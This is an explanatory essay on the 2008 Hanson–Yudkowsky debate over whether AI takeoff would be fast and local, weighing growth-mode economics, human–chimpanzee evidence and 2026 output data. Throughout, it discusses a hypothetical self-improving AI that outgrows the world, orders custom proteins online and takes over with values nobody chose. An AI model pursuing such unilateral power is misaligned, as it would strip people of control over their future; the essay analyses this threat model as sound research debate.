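# Robin Hanson's 2008 objections to a local fast AI takeoff, and how they have held up

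## What did the two sides claim in 2008?

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how artificial intelligence would overtake human beings on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Both thought that machines would eventually match people at mental work, with enormous consequences. They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could well improve itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined, a process he called "foom". Hanson gave this very low odds and expected many competing projects to lift the whole economy instead.

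A foom is both fast and local. "Local" means that one system or project outgrows the rest of the world combined, mostly by its own means. Hanson had little objection to the claim that takeoff would be fast, and much of the confusion about the debate comes from conflating the two properties.

### The people and the posts

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He studied "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would remain good for people however powerful it became.

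Hanson and Yudkowsky had a short exchange in June 2008, but the main debate began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly, keeping the improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Three days later he asked why a story about a small team of AI minds should be any more believable. Posts followed every day or two until mid-December, and MIRI later collected them in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

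The researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller also wrote guest posts. Both were closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on how dangerous the race to build such machines would be.

Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their new world than first movers in farming and industry did, and Hanson opposed it. The audience favoured the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, so the main effect was to make people undecided. Hanson counted this as a win but thought it meant little, because he believed contrarians usually win such debates.

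In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Hanson restated his objection in 2014, again on Overcoming Bias, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that took a local takeoff seriously.

### What they agreed on, and the odds

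On 18 November, in the post "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry risks, with almost no precedent. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. Programmers might write it by hand, or engineers might create it by emulation, which means making a working software copy of a particular human brain (Hanson came to call such a copy an "em"). Somebody ought to be working on making it friendly. The other three points, about method, were that long-run trends are suggestive but weak evidence, that mathematics and deep insight can work better than crude analogy, and that the many silly things people say on the subject are best ignored.

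On which route would succeed first they differed only modestly. Hanson guessed emulation, in roughly two to six decades, and Yudkowsky guessed hand-written AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed widely on how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

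Both figures are Hanson's, and both are bounds. In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky did not dispute the number but credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky's own estimate was probably well above 10%, since later in the debate he called a fast, local jump in capability "likely". The figure Hanson gave for himself covers a narrow event, so it is compatible with expecting AI to cause the greatest economic upheaval in history, as Hanson more or less did.

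### Yudkowsky's thesis

Hanson at first had to reconstruct the argument he was attacking. In his version, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which a brain cannot do, and the smarter it gets, the faster it improves. A system with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes any rival, whatever its starting point, so one computer might go from below human level to world domination in a few days. Yudkowsky did not accept this as his thesis and offered a rushed alternative in a comment, then a fuller one in a later post, "Recursive Self-Improvement".

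There he specified that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He said the resulting system would be far more intelligent than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). It would not need a robot body to start, because it could order custom proteins over the internet.

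His reason was a feedback loop that, he argued, had not existed before. Evolution built the human brain, and brains then built science, but no scientist has used a discovery to redesign the brain that made it. Suppose programmers ask an AI for a better way to store memories than the one it uses itself. The AI can install the improvement in itself and be better equipped for the next problem. This process, in which an AI's improvements make it better at finding further improvements, is called recursive self-improvement.

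Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year collects a total of y = m·t after t years, a straight line. An investor who puts the interest into more bonds has dy/dt = m·y, so y grows as e^(m·t). Yudkowsky used the example only to show why he would not extend old trends past the point where an AI starts improving itself. He did not believe that solving equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

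Yudkowsky also admitted that a closed loop of self-improvement may stop producing gains. A compiler (a program that translates and speeds up other programs) gets faster once when engineers run it on its own code, but running it again brings no further gain. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that self-improvement would either die out or explode, because a steady, moderate takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

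On 10 December Hanson described Yudkowsky's thesis as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky objected that he had in mind some years of human work to bring an AI to the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude up to nanotechnology, then more. The next day, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he stated his positions without defending them. He thought that an AI able to improve itself strongly and sustainably would climb to near the limits of the hardware it was running on, and that it would end up with values nobody had chosen unless its builders had taken extraordinary care. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years instead of a week.

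Yudkowsky's reason was that a week is a long time for a computer. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations one after another in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason why a takeoff should fall inside that narrow window. Hanson replied that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that it would still be a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented.

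### Fast and local are different claims

Hanson envisioned, roughly, an economy in which thousands of firms owned AI systems and total output doubled every month, but which no one had taken over. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in June 2008, he expected a break more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, although he complained on Overcoming Bias that the printed version was too bold and that his last draft had said "may". If the next jump in growth resembled the last two, he wrote in a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and a world economy that doubled every 15 years or so would double in a week to a month. (These figures do not quite match, since dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.) By December he was telling Yudkowsky to watch for a transition some time in the next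 century, lasting several years, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster.

In his summary, Hanson named locality as the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky had already remarked that most critics objected to "fast" and Hanson to "local". Hanson stated his objection most clearly in his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He rejected a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts out unable to beat a single person with ordinary tools and takes over the world within weeks. He granted that smarter machines may greatly speed up growth, and that the growth may be uneven, but wrote that "this degree of unevenness seems implausibly extreme". He argued that if better software makes it easier to write better software, that should help everyone who writes software, and he asked what would let one small project innovate faster than all the others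 together.

The speed of a takeoff and how local it is are not fully independent. At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that speeding up one project, with everything else held constant, makes a local outcome more likely. Yudkowsky later gave a deliberately absurd example: if some trick turned an AI into a superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no runner-up would find the same trick in that time. A local outcome depends on how quickly a leader improves compared with how quickly its improvements reach everyone else. Evidence about speed is therefore also relevant to Hanson's position, but only when combined with evidence about how far ahead leaders get and how long they stay ahead.

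### Hanson's objections

Hanson worked out his own scenario for emulations. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. The first to succeed would be perhaps a year ahead of the next, and would spend its time making its emulations cheaper. It might earn trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but it would not take over. Four objections to a local takeoff run through this scenario and the rest of his posts:

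- Growth is usually broad, because many factors in many places improve together and the whole economy speeds up with them.
- Innovations leak, so that rivals soon copy much of what a leader has discovered.
- Systems trade and compete, which makes each of them depend on others and gives rivals every reason to close a gap.
- Easy gains run out, since developers take the cheap improvements first and find the later ones harder.

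Hanson's objections rested on his view that a mind is powerful mainly because it holds many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which he called content. Yudkowsky attributed that power mostly to a few deep insights into design, or architecture.

Shulman replied that even emulations could produce a hard takeoff. Knowledge, measured as the researcher-years s already spent on improving the emulation software, grows at the rate ds/dt = h·e, where h is the project's stock of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. e itself rises with s, and growth is steady only if it does so in one particular way. With ten times the hardware, the same project may go from slow progress to an explosion. A government could provide that hardware by seizing the project and giving it a large part of the nation's server farms. Miller expected governments to anticipate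 the prize and spend trillions on it, and the American and Chinese militaries to take risks with safety for fear of losing. Hanson replied that both Shulman and Miller assumed everybody would behave as if in a total war. He said emulations would spread as other cost-cutting technologies do, because firms and nations profit from using them.

### How developers train AI now

Developers trained the leading AI systems of 2026 on text, rather than writing out their knowledge by hand or scanning a brain, the two routes that the debaters discussed. A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. The training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter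 slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it to predict.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as running the repaired program's tests, scores each attempt. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

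Both stages use computing power, which developers measure in arithmetic operations and buy as specialised chips. They also need chips for the experiments that guide what they train next, and for running the finished model, often in thousands of copies at once. A model of this kind contributes to AI development as a human researcher would, by writing code and running experiments for a successor, which must then be trained itself. It does not ordinarily improve itself by editing its own parameters, whereas Yudkowsky's AI improves itself by editing its source code.

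## Would growth speed up everywhere or in one place?

Hanson began his case for a broad takeoff with economic history. He divided the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy, or whatever preceded it, doubled at a roughly steady rate. The doubling time fell abruptly at each change of mode, and in the two most recent changes the gains spread well beyond the people who started them. He expected the arrival of human-level machines to follow a broadly similar pattern.

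### The growth modes

Hanson tracked the hunting era by population and the later eras by world product, the value of everything that people produce. In IEEE Spectrum he gave roughly these figures:

| Mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
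| Industry | last few centuries | 15 years | 60 times | 10 |

Each change took much less time than a single doubling under the old mode. Hanson forecast a doubling every week to a month by assuming that the next mode would outpace industry by a factor in the same range as the earlier speedups. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first unusual growth figures, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He was less precise about the date. The next transition was already overdue, judging by the number of doublings in the hunting and farming eras. If the industrial era instead lasted 16 doublings, the number animal brains went through in size before humans appeared, the transition would come by about 2075.

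The forecast does not quite match the speed-ups in the table, and the research behind the article probably explains why. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product over 2 million years. He first tried adding exponentials, so that every mode exists from the start and dominates once it becomes the largest. This needed four terms, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

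Hanson preferred a formula that combines an old mode x with a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The larger a is, the more abrupt the change. With this formula he needed only three modes, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The 6.3 years is much shorter than the 15 years that economists observe because the formula puts the world in the middle of a long, slow transition, with industry not overtaking farming until 2020. If the next transition speeds up growth by the same factors as earlier ones, the next doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

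Hanson also argued that machine intelligence would cause the change. Improving one part of a large system brings diminishing returns, so an advance confined to one sector could not speed up the whole economy much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output, but wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines able to do most mental work would relieve the one shortage that affects every sector, the shortage of labor, and factories could make them far faster than people can raise and train workers. Their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would put more money into better computers. The argument does not depend on machines becoming smarter than people.

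### Who gained from earlier transitions

World totals cannot show whether one group captured the growth, so Hanson addressed that question in two posts from June 2008. In *History of Transition Inequality* he compared how far the pioneers of each growth mode displaced everyone else. All living humans seem to descend from a few thousand individuals at most. The first farmers displaced others less completely. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied perhaps 20–50% of the later population, and locals who copied their methods supplied the rest. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied its share of descendants by less than 2.5.

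The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three reasons why pioneers' advantage had shrunk. Fewer generations now pass during each doubling, so pioneers have less time to outbreed everyone else. People can copy an idea without being replaced by those who had it first. Groups that depend on one another also find it harder to displace one another, so Britain gained little relative to its neighbours, while Western Europe gained a good deal relative to outsiders. He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

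This is the part of the historical argument that bears directly on locality, and it is weak. It relies on three data points and counts descendants, a poor measure of power in the industrial era. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in economic output than in population, and a reader objected that inequality of power was the kind worth worrying about. Hanson also conceded that his first explanation depended on the length of a generation, and software can copy itself in minutes. The other two explanations seem stronger, but they depend on how well AI developers can keep secrets and how much they need one another, which the history of farming cannot settle.

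### Sixty doublings in a week

By December 2008 Hanson had turned the same history into an argument from incredulity. In "What Core Argument?", he measured an AI by its total capacity to do things, something like its economic product. The world held roughly 10^10 people, so an AI able to take it over had to be about 10^10 times as capable as one person, and it would start out far less capable than one person. He therefore arrived at his figure of more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in a week, which he also gave as sixty doublings.

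Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours for a week. By Hanson's count, the human economy had doubled about 26 times in 2 million years. He knew of almost no growth economist or AI researcher who would expect growth that fast.

This calculation depends heavily on its starting point. Hanson put world product at about $50 trillion a year, and twenty orders of magnitude below that is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A real project would begin with programmers and computers that cost far more. If its capacity were worth $5 million a year at the start, it would have to grow ten-million-fold to match the rest of the world, which takes about 23 doublings.

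Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had a less extreme increase in mind. The two to six orders of magnitude he expected between the critical point and nanotechnology are 7 to 20 doublings, and his argument did not require them to happen within a week. Even 23 doublings, spread over the two years he was willing to allow, come to about one a month, which is within the range Hanson forecast for the whole world economy. The calculation is therefore a strong objection to a one-week foom but only a weak one if the foom takes two years. To argue against the slower version, Hanson has to explain why one project could not grow that fast while everyone else kept growing at close to the old rate.

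Hanson argued that in a real economy dozens of factors improve together, and many of them speed one another up, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. If you model only two factors that reinforce each other and leave out the rest, including diminishing returns, you can write equations in which growth goes to infinity. Hanson wrote that a foom requires a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it. The point is fair, but it leaves open how strong the loop is when an AI does the research. Economists' models of research feedback give different answers depending on their assumptions.

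### The outside view and the weak inside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of evidence could answer this question. Hanson used Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's distinction between inside and outside views. An inside view forecasts an event by imagining the particular steps and obstacles involved, while an outside view starts from the statistics of similar past cases. People who plan projects rely heavily on inside views and are usually too optimistic, and Hanson thought nearly everything written about superintelligence had the same fault. He predicted that readers would make excuses for treating this case as an exception.

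Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems drawn from "a barrel of causally similar problems", but thought it failed when the causes changed. His main example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He thought it reasonable to extend the trend seven years from 2008, but not past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers had produced it by thinking at human speed. If better minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress should accelerate, though nobody could say by how much. He called this approach a "weak inside view", which meant looking at the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favored one side.

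Hanson disliked the contrast between deep causes and surface trends. He argued that all reasoning uses abstractions that ignore some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. For example, a hammer's texture matters to how it would look on a wall, but not to how hard it is to carry. Hanson relied on abstractions from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out on many different cases over decades, whereas few people besides Yudkowsky had used Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who groups brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word has already nearly assumed that the AI will resemble the others.

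Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that the biggest accelerations follow changes in the process that does the improving, such as the invention of sex in biology or of writing and science among humans, and he checked this against the historical record. Perhaps two of five major events in the fossil record fitted. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had overinterpreted him and that population was the wrong thing to count. For example, a better-designed wolf might use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, and there would then be fewer wolves. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next such change to speed up growth if past ones had no visible effect on it. Yudkowsky never gave a measurable answer, and this is the weakest part of his case.

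Yudkowsky had a better argument against forecasting one doubling time regardless of the cause. He suggested that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the economy's doubling time down to seven years, while an AI that could redesign itself would not be bound to a doubling time of one month. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over the possible next innovations, and that he was uncertain which would produce which rates. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical pattern of growth speedups did not continue, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

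Given that answer, the pattern of growth modes has up to an even chance of failing. It cannot by itself justify Hanson's estimate that the odds of a sudden, local takeover were below 1%, so the rest of his confidence has to come from his other objections.

The argument has changed little since. In a later post, Hanson still expected that, if past trends held, the economy would go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and would then double every few months or faster. A reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, asked what rule determines when such a trend applies. It argued that nobody would judge whether a 100-megaton bomb could cause extinction by noting that economic transitions normally take longer than a few minutes. Hanson answered that his critic had no other basis for estimating rates and was appealing only to uncertainty.

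### Can four transitions support a forecast?

Hanson listed past transitions to animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth in the same quantity can be compared before and after only the last two, because there was no world product to measure before humans. His forecast therefore depends on two ratios and is sensitive to small choices. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email of June 1998, Hanson gave the next doubling time as one month to four years. His sum of four exponentials implies a doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years, and his preferred formula implies about two weeks. Hanson was suitably cautious in the abstract of another version of the paper, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

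Hanson tested his curves on past data. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials gave a 35-fold increase in world product over the twentieth century, and the actual increase was 37-fold. The formula he preferred gave only 22-fold, because it dated the arrival of industry about 40 years too late. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, so he judged the method better at estimating growth rates than dates. But this tested whether the curves could follow a growth mode that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting one that has not.

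The early data are also poor. Ege Erdil noted in *Phase transitions and AGI*, written for an essay contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, that the hunting era might have begun around 200,000 BC instead of 2 million. Hunters would then have doubled their numbers about every 10,000 years, and farming would have sped up growth by a factor of ten or so. Another tenfold speed-up would cut today's doubling time from 15 years to a year and a half, rather than to the weeks forecast using the earlier date.

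Erdil also estimated when the industrial mode might end, treating the number of doublings in each mode as a draw from a probability distribution. With an exponential distribution, he got a 14% chance that the mode would end within two more doublings, and a median of around seven. A heavier-tailed distribution put the end much further off. Regardless of the distribution, he concluded that a calm economy is weak evidence that no transition is coming, because past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time ahead.

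There may have been no separate growth modes. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) models the growth rate of world product as proportional to y^B, where y is world product. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Using data going back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The median date for infinity was 2047. Since output cannot become infinite, he took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it seems. An earlier projection gives reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and got infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

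Continuous acceleration does not fit the last two centuries well. When fitted to data up to 1700, Roodman's model gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. The model has also overestimated growth since about 1990. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted that the acceleration may have come in episodes. He also complained that Hanson, like almost everyone else in the field, had never specified a model of the errors, which is needed to tell how much better one curve fits than another.

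Hanson's curves also have problems. In a debate with Erdil under the LessWrong copy of *Phase transitions and AGI*, a critic counted eight adjustable parameters, enough to fit almost any history. The critic also pointed out that a 6.3-year doubling time means growth of 12% a year, and that the world economy should have been accelerating towards that rate. Its growth has slowed since 1960 instead. In Britain, where industry began, output was already growing by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, several times faster than in a typical farming society, and then grew by about 2% a year. That looks more like gradual acceleration than a sudden jump, and Erdil conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

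A fairly modest version of Hanson's argument survives. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and it could do so again with little notice. Holden Karnofsky reached much the same view in *A note on historical economic growth*. He saw no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but thought explosive growth was possible this century whether growth had risen in steps or accelerated smoothly. Hanson's projection that the economy would double every week to month deserves little weight.

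### The economy in late 2026

Output statistics show neither kind of takeoff. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. That is strong growth, but at that rate an economy takes more than 16 years to double. Part of the growth came from business investment in AI, and spending on data centres counts towards output whether or not they later make anyone more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour had risen 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its range for the previous two years.

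Meanwhile, AI's measured ability to do paid work has risen very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

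Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer one explanation for why so large a gain in ability has made so little difference to output. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks where a machine can check the answer and open-ended ones. Unlike a freelance project, much of the work inside a firm doesn't come with a brief and a finished product that someone can judge, and a firm may have to reorganise before it can hand that work over.

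If they are right, Hanson's broad takeoff will be slower than his growth modes suggest, because it depends on thousands of firms learning to use the machines. The same delay would have less effect on the AI that Yudkowsky described, which works mainly on itself and needs customers only to the extent that its developer needs their money.

Flat output figures fit both Hanson's account and Yudkowsky's. When Hanson simulated a transition to a two-week doubling time, the growth rate rose by less than 0.4% of its former value in the last ordinary year and by 6% in the first year of noticeable change. If growth had been 4%, a 6% rise would add about a quarter of a percentage point, well within normal variation. Six years later, the simulated economy had grown by a larger factor than in the previous 2 million years. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI is economically unimportant until it reaches the critical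 point, so output figures would show no sign of it beforehand either.

The statistics should become more informative once automated work makes up a sizeable part of the economy. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it reaches a tenth of output, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a similar test, based on how long successive doublings of world output take. A long period of growth at these rates before anything more dramatic would be strong evidence against a sudden foom. It would be weaker evidence about whether the growth was local, because national accounts add all producers together and would show the same 10% growth whether it came from one firm or ten thousand.

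## Did brains or culture put humans ahead of chimpanzees?

Yudkowsky's main historical example of a local takeoff was the human species. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago and, by his figure, still share 95% of their genetic material. Humans have since built cities and nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees live much as they did before. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind's design can bring an enormous gain in power. Hanson thought chimpanzees fell behind because they had no way to acquire what humans had gained.

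Humans' advantage over chimpanzees includes culture, the knowledge and skill that people learn from one another and pass on. If culture explains most of the gap, the comparison is weaker evidence about what a cleverer design could do for a single AI.

### A small change in design

In "Surprised by Brains", posted on 23 November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined two observers discussing early humans before they had achieved anything. The Believer expects creatures with brains and language to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic replies that evolution takes far longer to produce such machines, that returns must diminish, and that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains and will surely keep up by trading ideas with humans. The Skeptic, who sounds a lot like Hanson, turns out to be wrong. This shows that sensible-sounding objections can fail, but Yudkowsky chose a case in which he already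 knew that the Believer was right.

The next day Yudkowsky suggested how the gap might have opened. Apes that were better at modelling one another's minds might have become better at modelling their own, which might have helped them develop language, then politics, then a contest to outwit each other. Natural selection need not have sped up during this "cascade", because each improvement made the next one possible. He admitted that the fossil record does not show what happened in what order.

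Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues more carefully about returns. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. The paper argues that evolution did not need a hundred times as much brain to get from early hominids to modern humans, so it is wrong to assume that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in many species' brains, concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size.

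Yudkowsky also drew an inference from the brain's energy use. A human brain takes roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with less brain. If more thinking would bring it little benefit, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and spend the energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. (Economists know a similar effect as the Jevons paradox: when lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting.)

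His third argument used a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a small fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes about 87,500 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. Since complex adaptations must build on earlier ones, evolution could hardly have produced the human brain through a long series of improvements that each gave only a tiny advantage.

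These are good arguments against sharply diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence. However, they concern returns in surviving offspring, which may differ from returns in the ability to invent things. Yudkowsky himself noted one reason, which is that if everyone wants to mate with the cleverest individual, being slightly cleverer brings an outsized reward. Culture is another reason. Once a group has useful things to teach, individuals who learn them well benefit even if they never invent anything, and brains may have grown because of this.

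The comparison with chimpanzees also gives no evidence about returns beyond the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepted that there had been no strong selection for larger brains in recent times. He expected returns to continue beyond the human level because human minds have obvious defects, such as most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He may well be right, but his argument rests on psychology and computing rather than on the comparison with chimpanzees.

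### Why chimpanzees did not catch up

Hanson replied to "Surprised by Brains" in a comment. He argued that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when early humans happened to evolve an important improvement to the brain, chimpanzees could not get it, and it could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, and this leakage limited how far the first people to have an idea could pull ahead. Hanson wrote that the key question was what barrier would stop future innovations from leaking in the same way.

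Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that an AI would improve by rewriting the software of its own mind. Humans cannot install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons, so they would be left out even if AIs traded such improvements among themselves. Hanson replied that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue clearly why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the other AIs.

Yudkowsky had given a good reason why humans might end up in the position of chimpanzees, but Hanson was asking why all the other AIs would end up there too. If AIs collectively left humans behind, the result could be terrible for humans even without a local takeoff.

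By 2013 Yudkowsky had largely accepted Hanson's account of the species boundary. He wrote that a feedback loop between brains and selection would not have put hominids far ahead if their genetic improvements had also been spreading to other primates. Improvements might likewise fail to spread between AIs, either because their designs were too different or because leading projects kept their research secret. He still leaned towards a local outcome, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large enough to matter more than whether improvements spread. But he thought Hanson had a point in arguing that successful designs would become more alike, and he noted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms.

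Hanson made the stronger argument here. Humans gained a large improvement and chimpanzees could copy almost none of it, so the example cannot show that a large improvement is enough by itself to put one group far ahead. It does show how far two populations can diverge when one can barely copy the other.

### What evolution selected for

In 2018 Paul Christiano made a different objection, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that natural selection had not been favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on knowledge, because those abilities did little to help a chimpanzee reproduce. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but those changes did not spread until selection happened to favour them. A group gains a great deal when its members share what they know, but selection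 acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano expected them to find such simple changes while their systems were still weak, so their usefulness would rise more smoothly than human power did.

In a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argued, it added a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimpanzee and got a mind that could handle a huge range of new problems. Brains that had evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours could also build nuclear plants. He concluded that some designs must become far more general after a small change, and that developers might come across one. He pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant "brain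 tech" and much less than 10% of the impact.

Ngo was unsure who was right. He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave a 40% chance that culture is of little use to animals without strong general and social skills, 45% that selection does not favour it directly, and 15% that it is too complex for them to evolve. The second explanation supports Christiano's view. The other two suggest that some abilities arrive abruptly once others are in place, which could also happen in AI. Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice simple, powerful improvements, since the field had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*.

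In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah objected that this makes evolution sound like a careless engineer. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of years spent on physics. The student's algebra would improve suddenly, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else before. Developers who test every system for usefulness would be less likely to see such a jump in usefulness, even if they were no better than evolution at finding improvements.

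Christiano's argument seems to fit later events better. AI systems have sold well while still failing at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, whereas no species between chimpanzees and humans survives to do part of a human's work. But the best score on that index has risen very fast, so progress through intermediate steps can still be rapid. Yudkowsky could also reply that the most general designs have yet to appear.

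### What children and apes learn from others

If humans mainly have better brains, they should outperform other apes on most kinds of problem, including those that an individual solves alone. According to the cultural-intelligence hypothesis, social skills for learning from other people set humans apart. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes how Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same tasks. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees with an average age of ten on tasks about the physical world, but much better than both species of ape on the social tasks.

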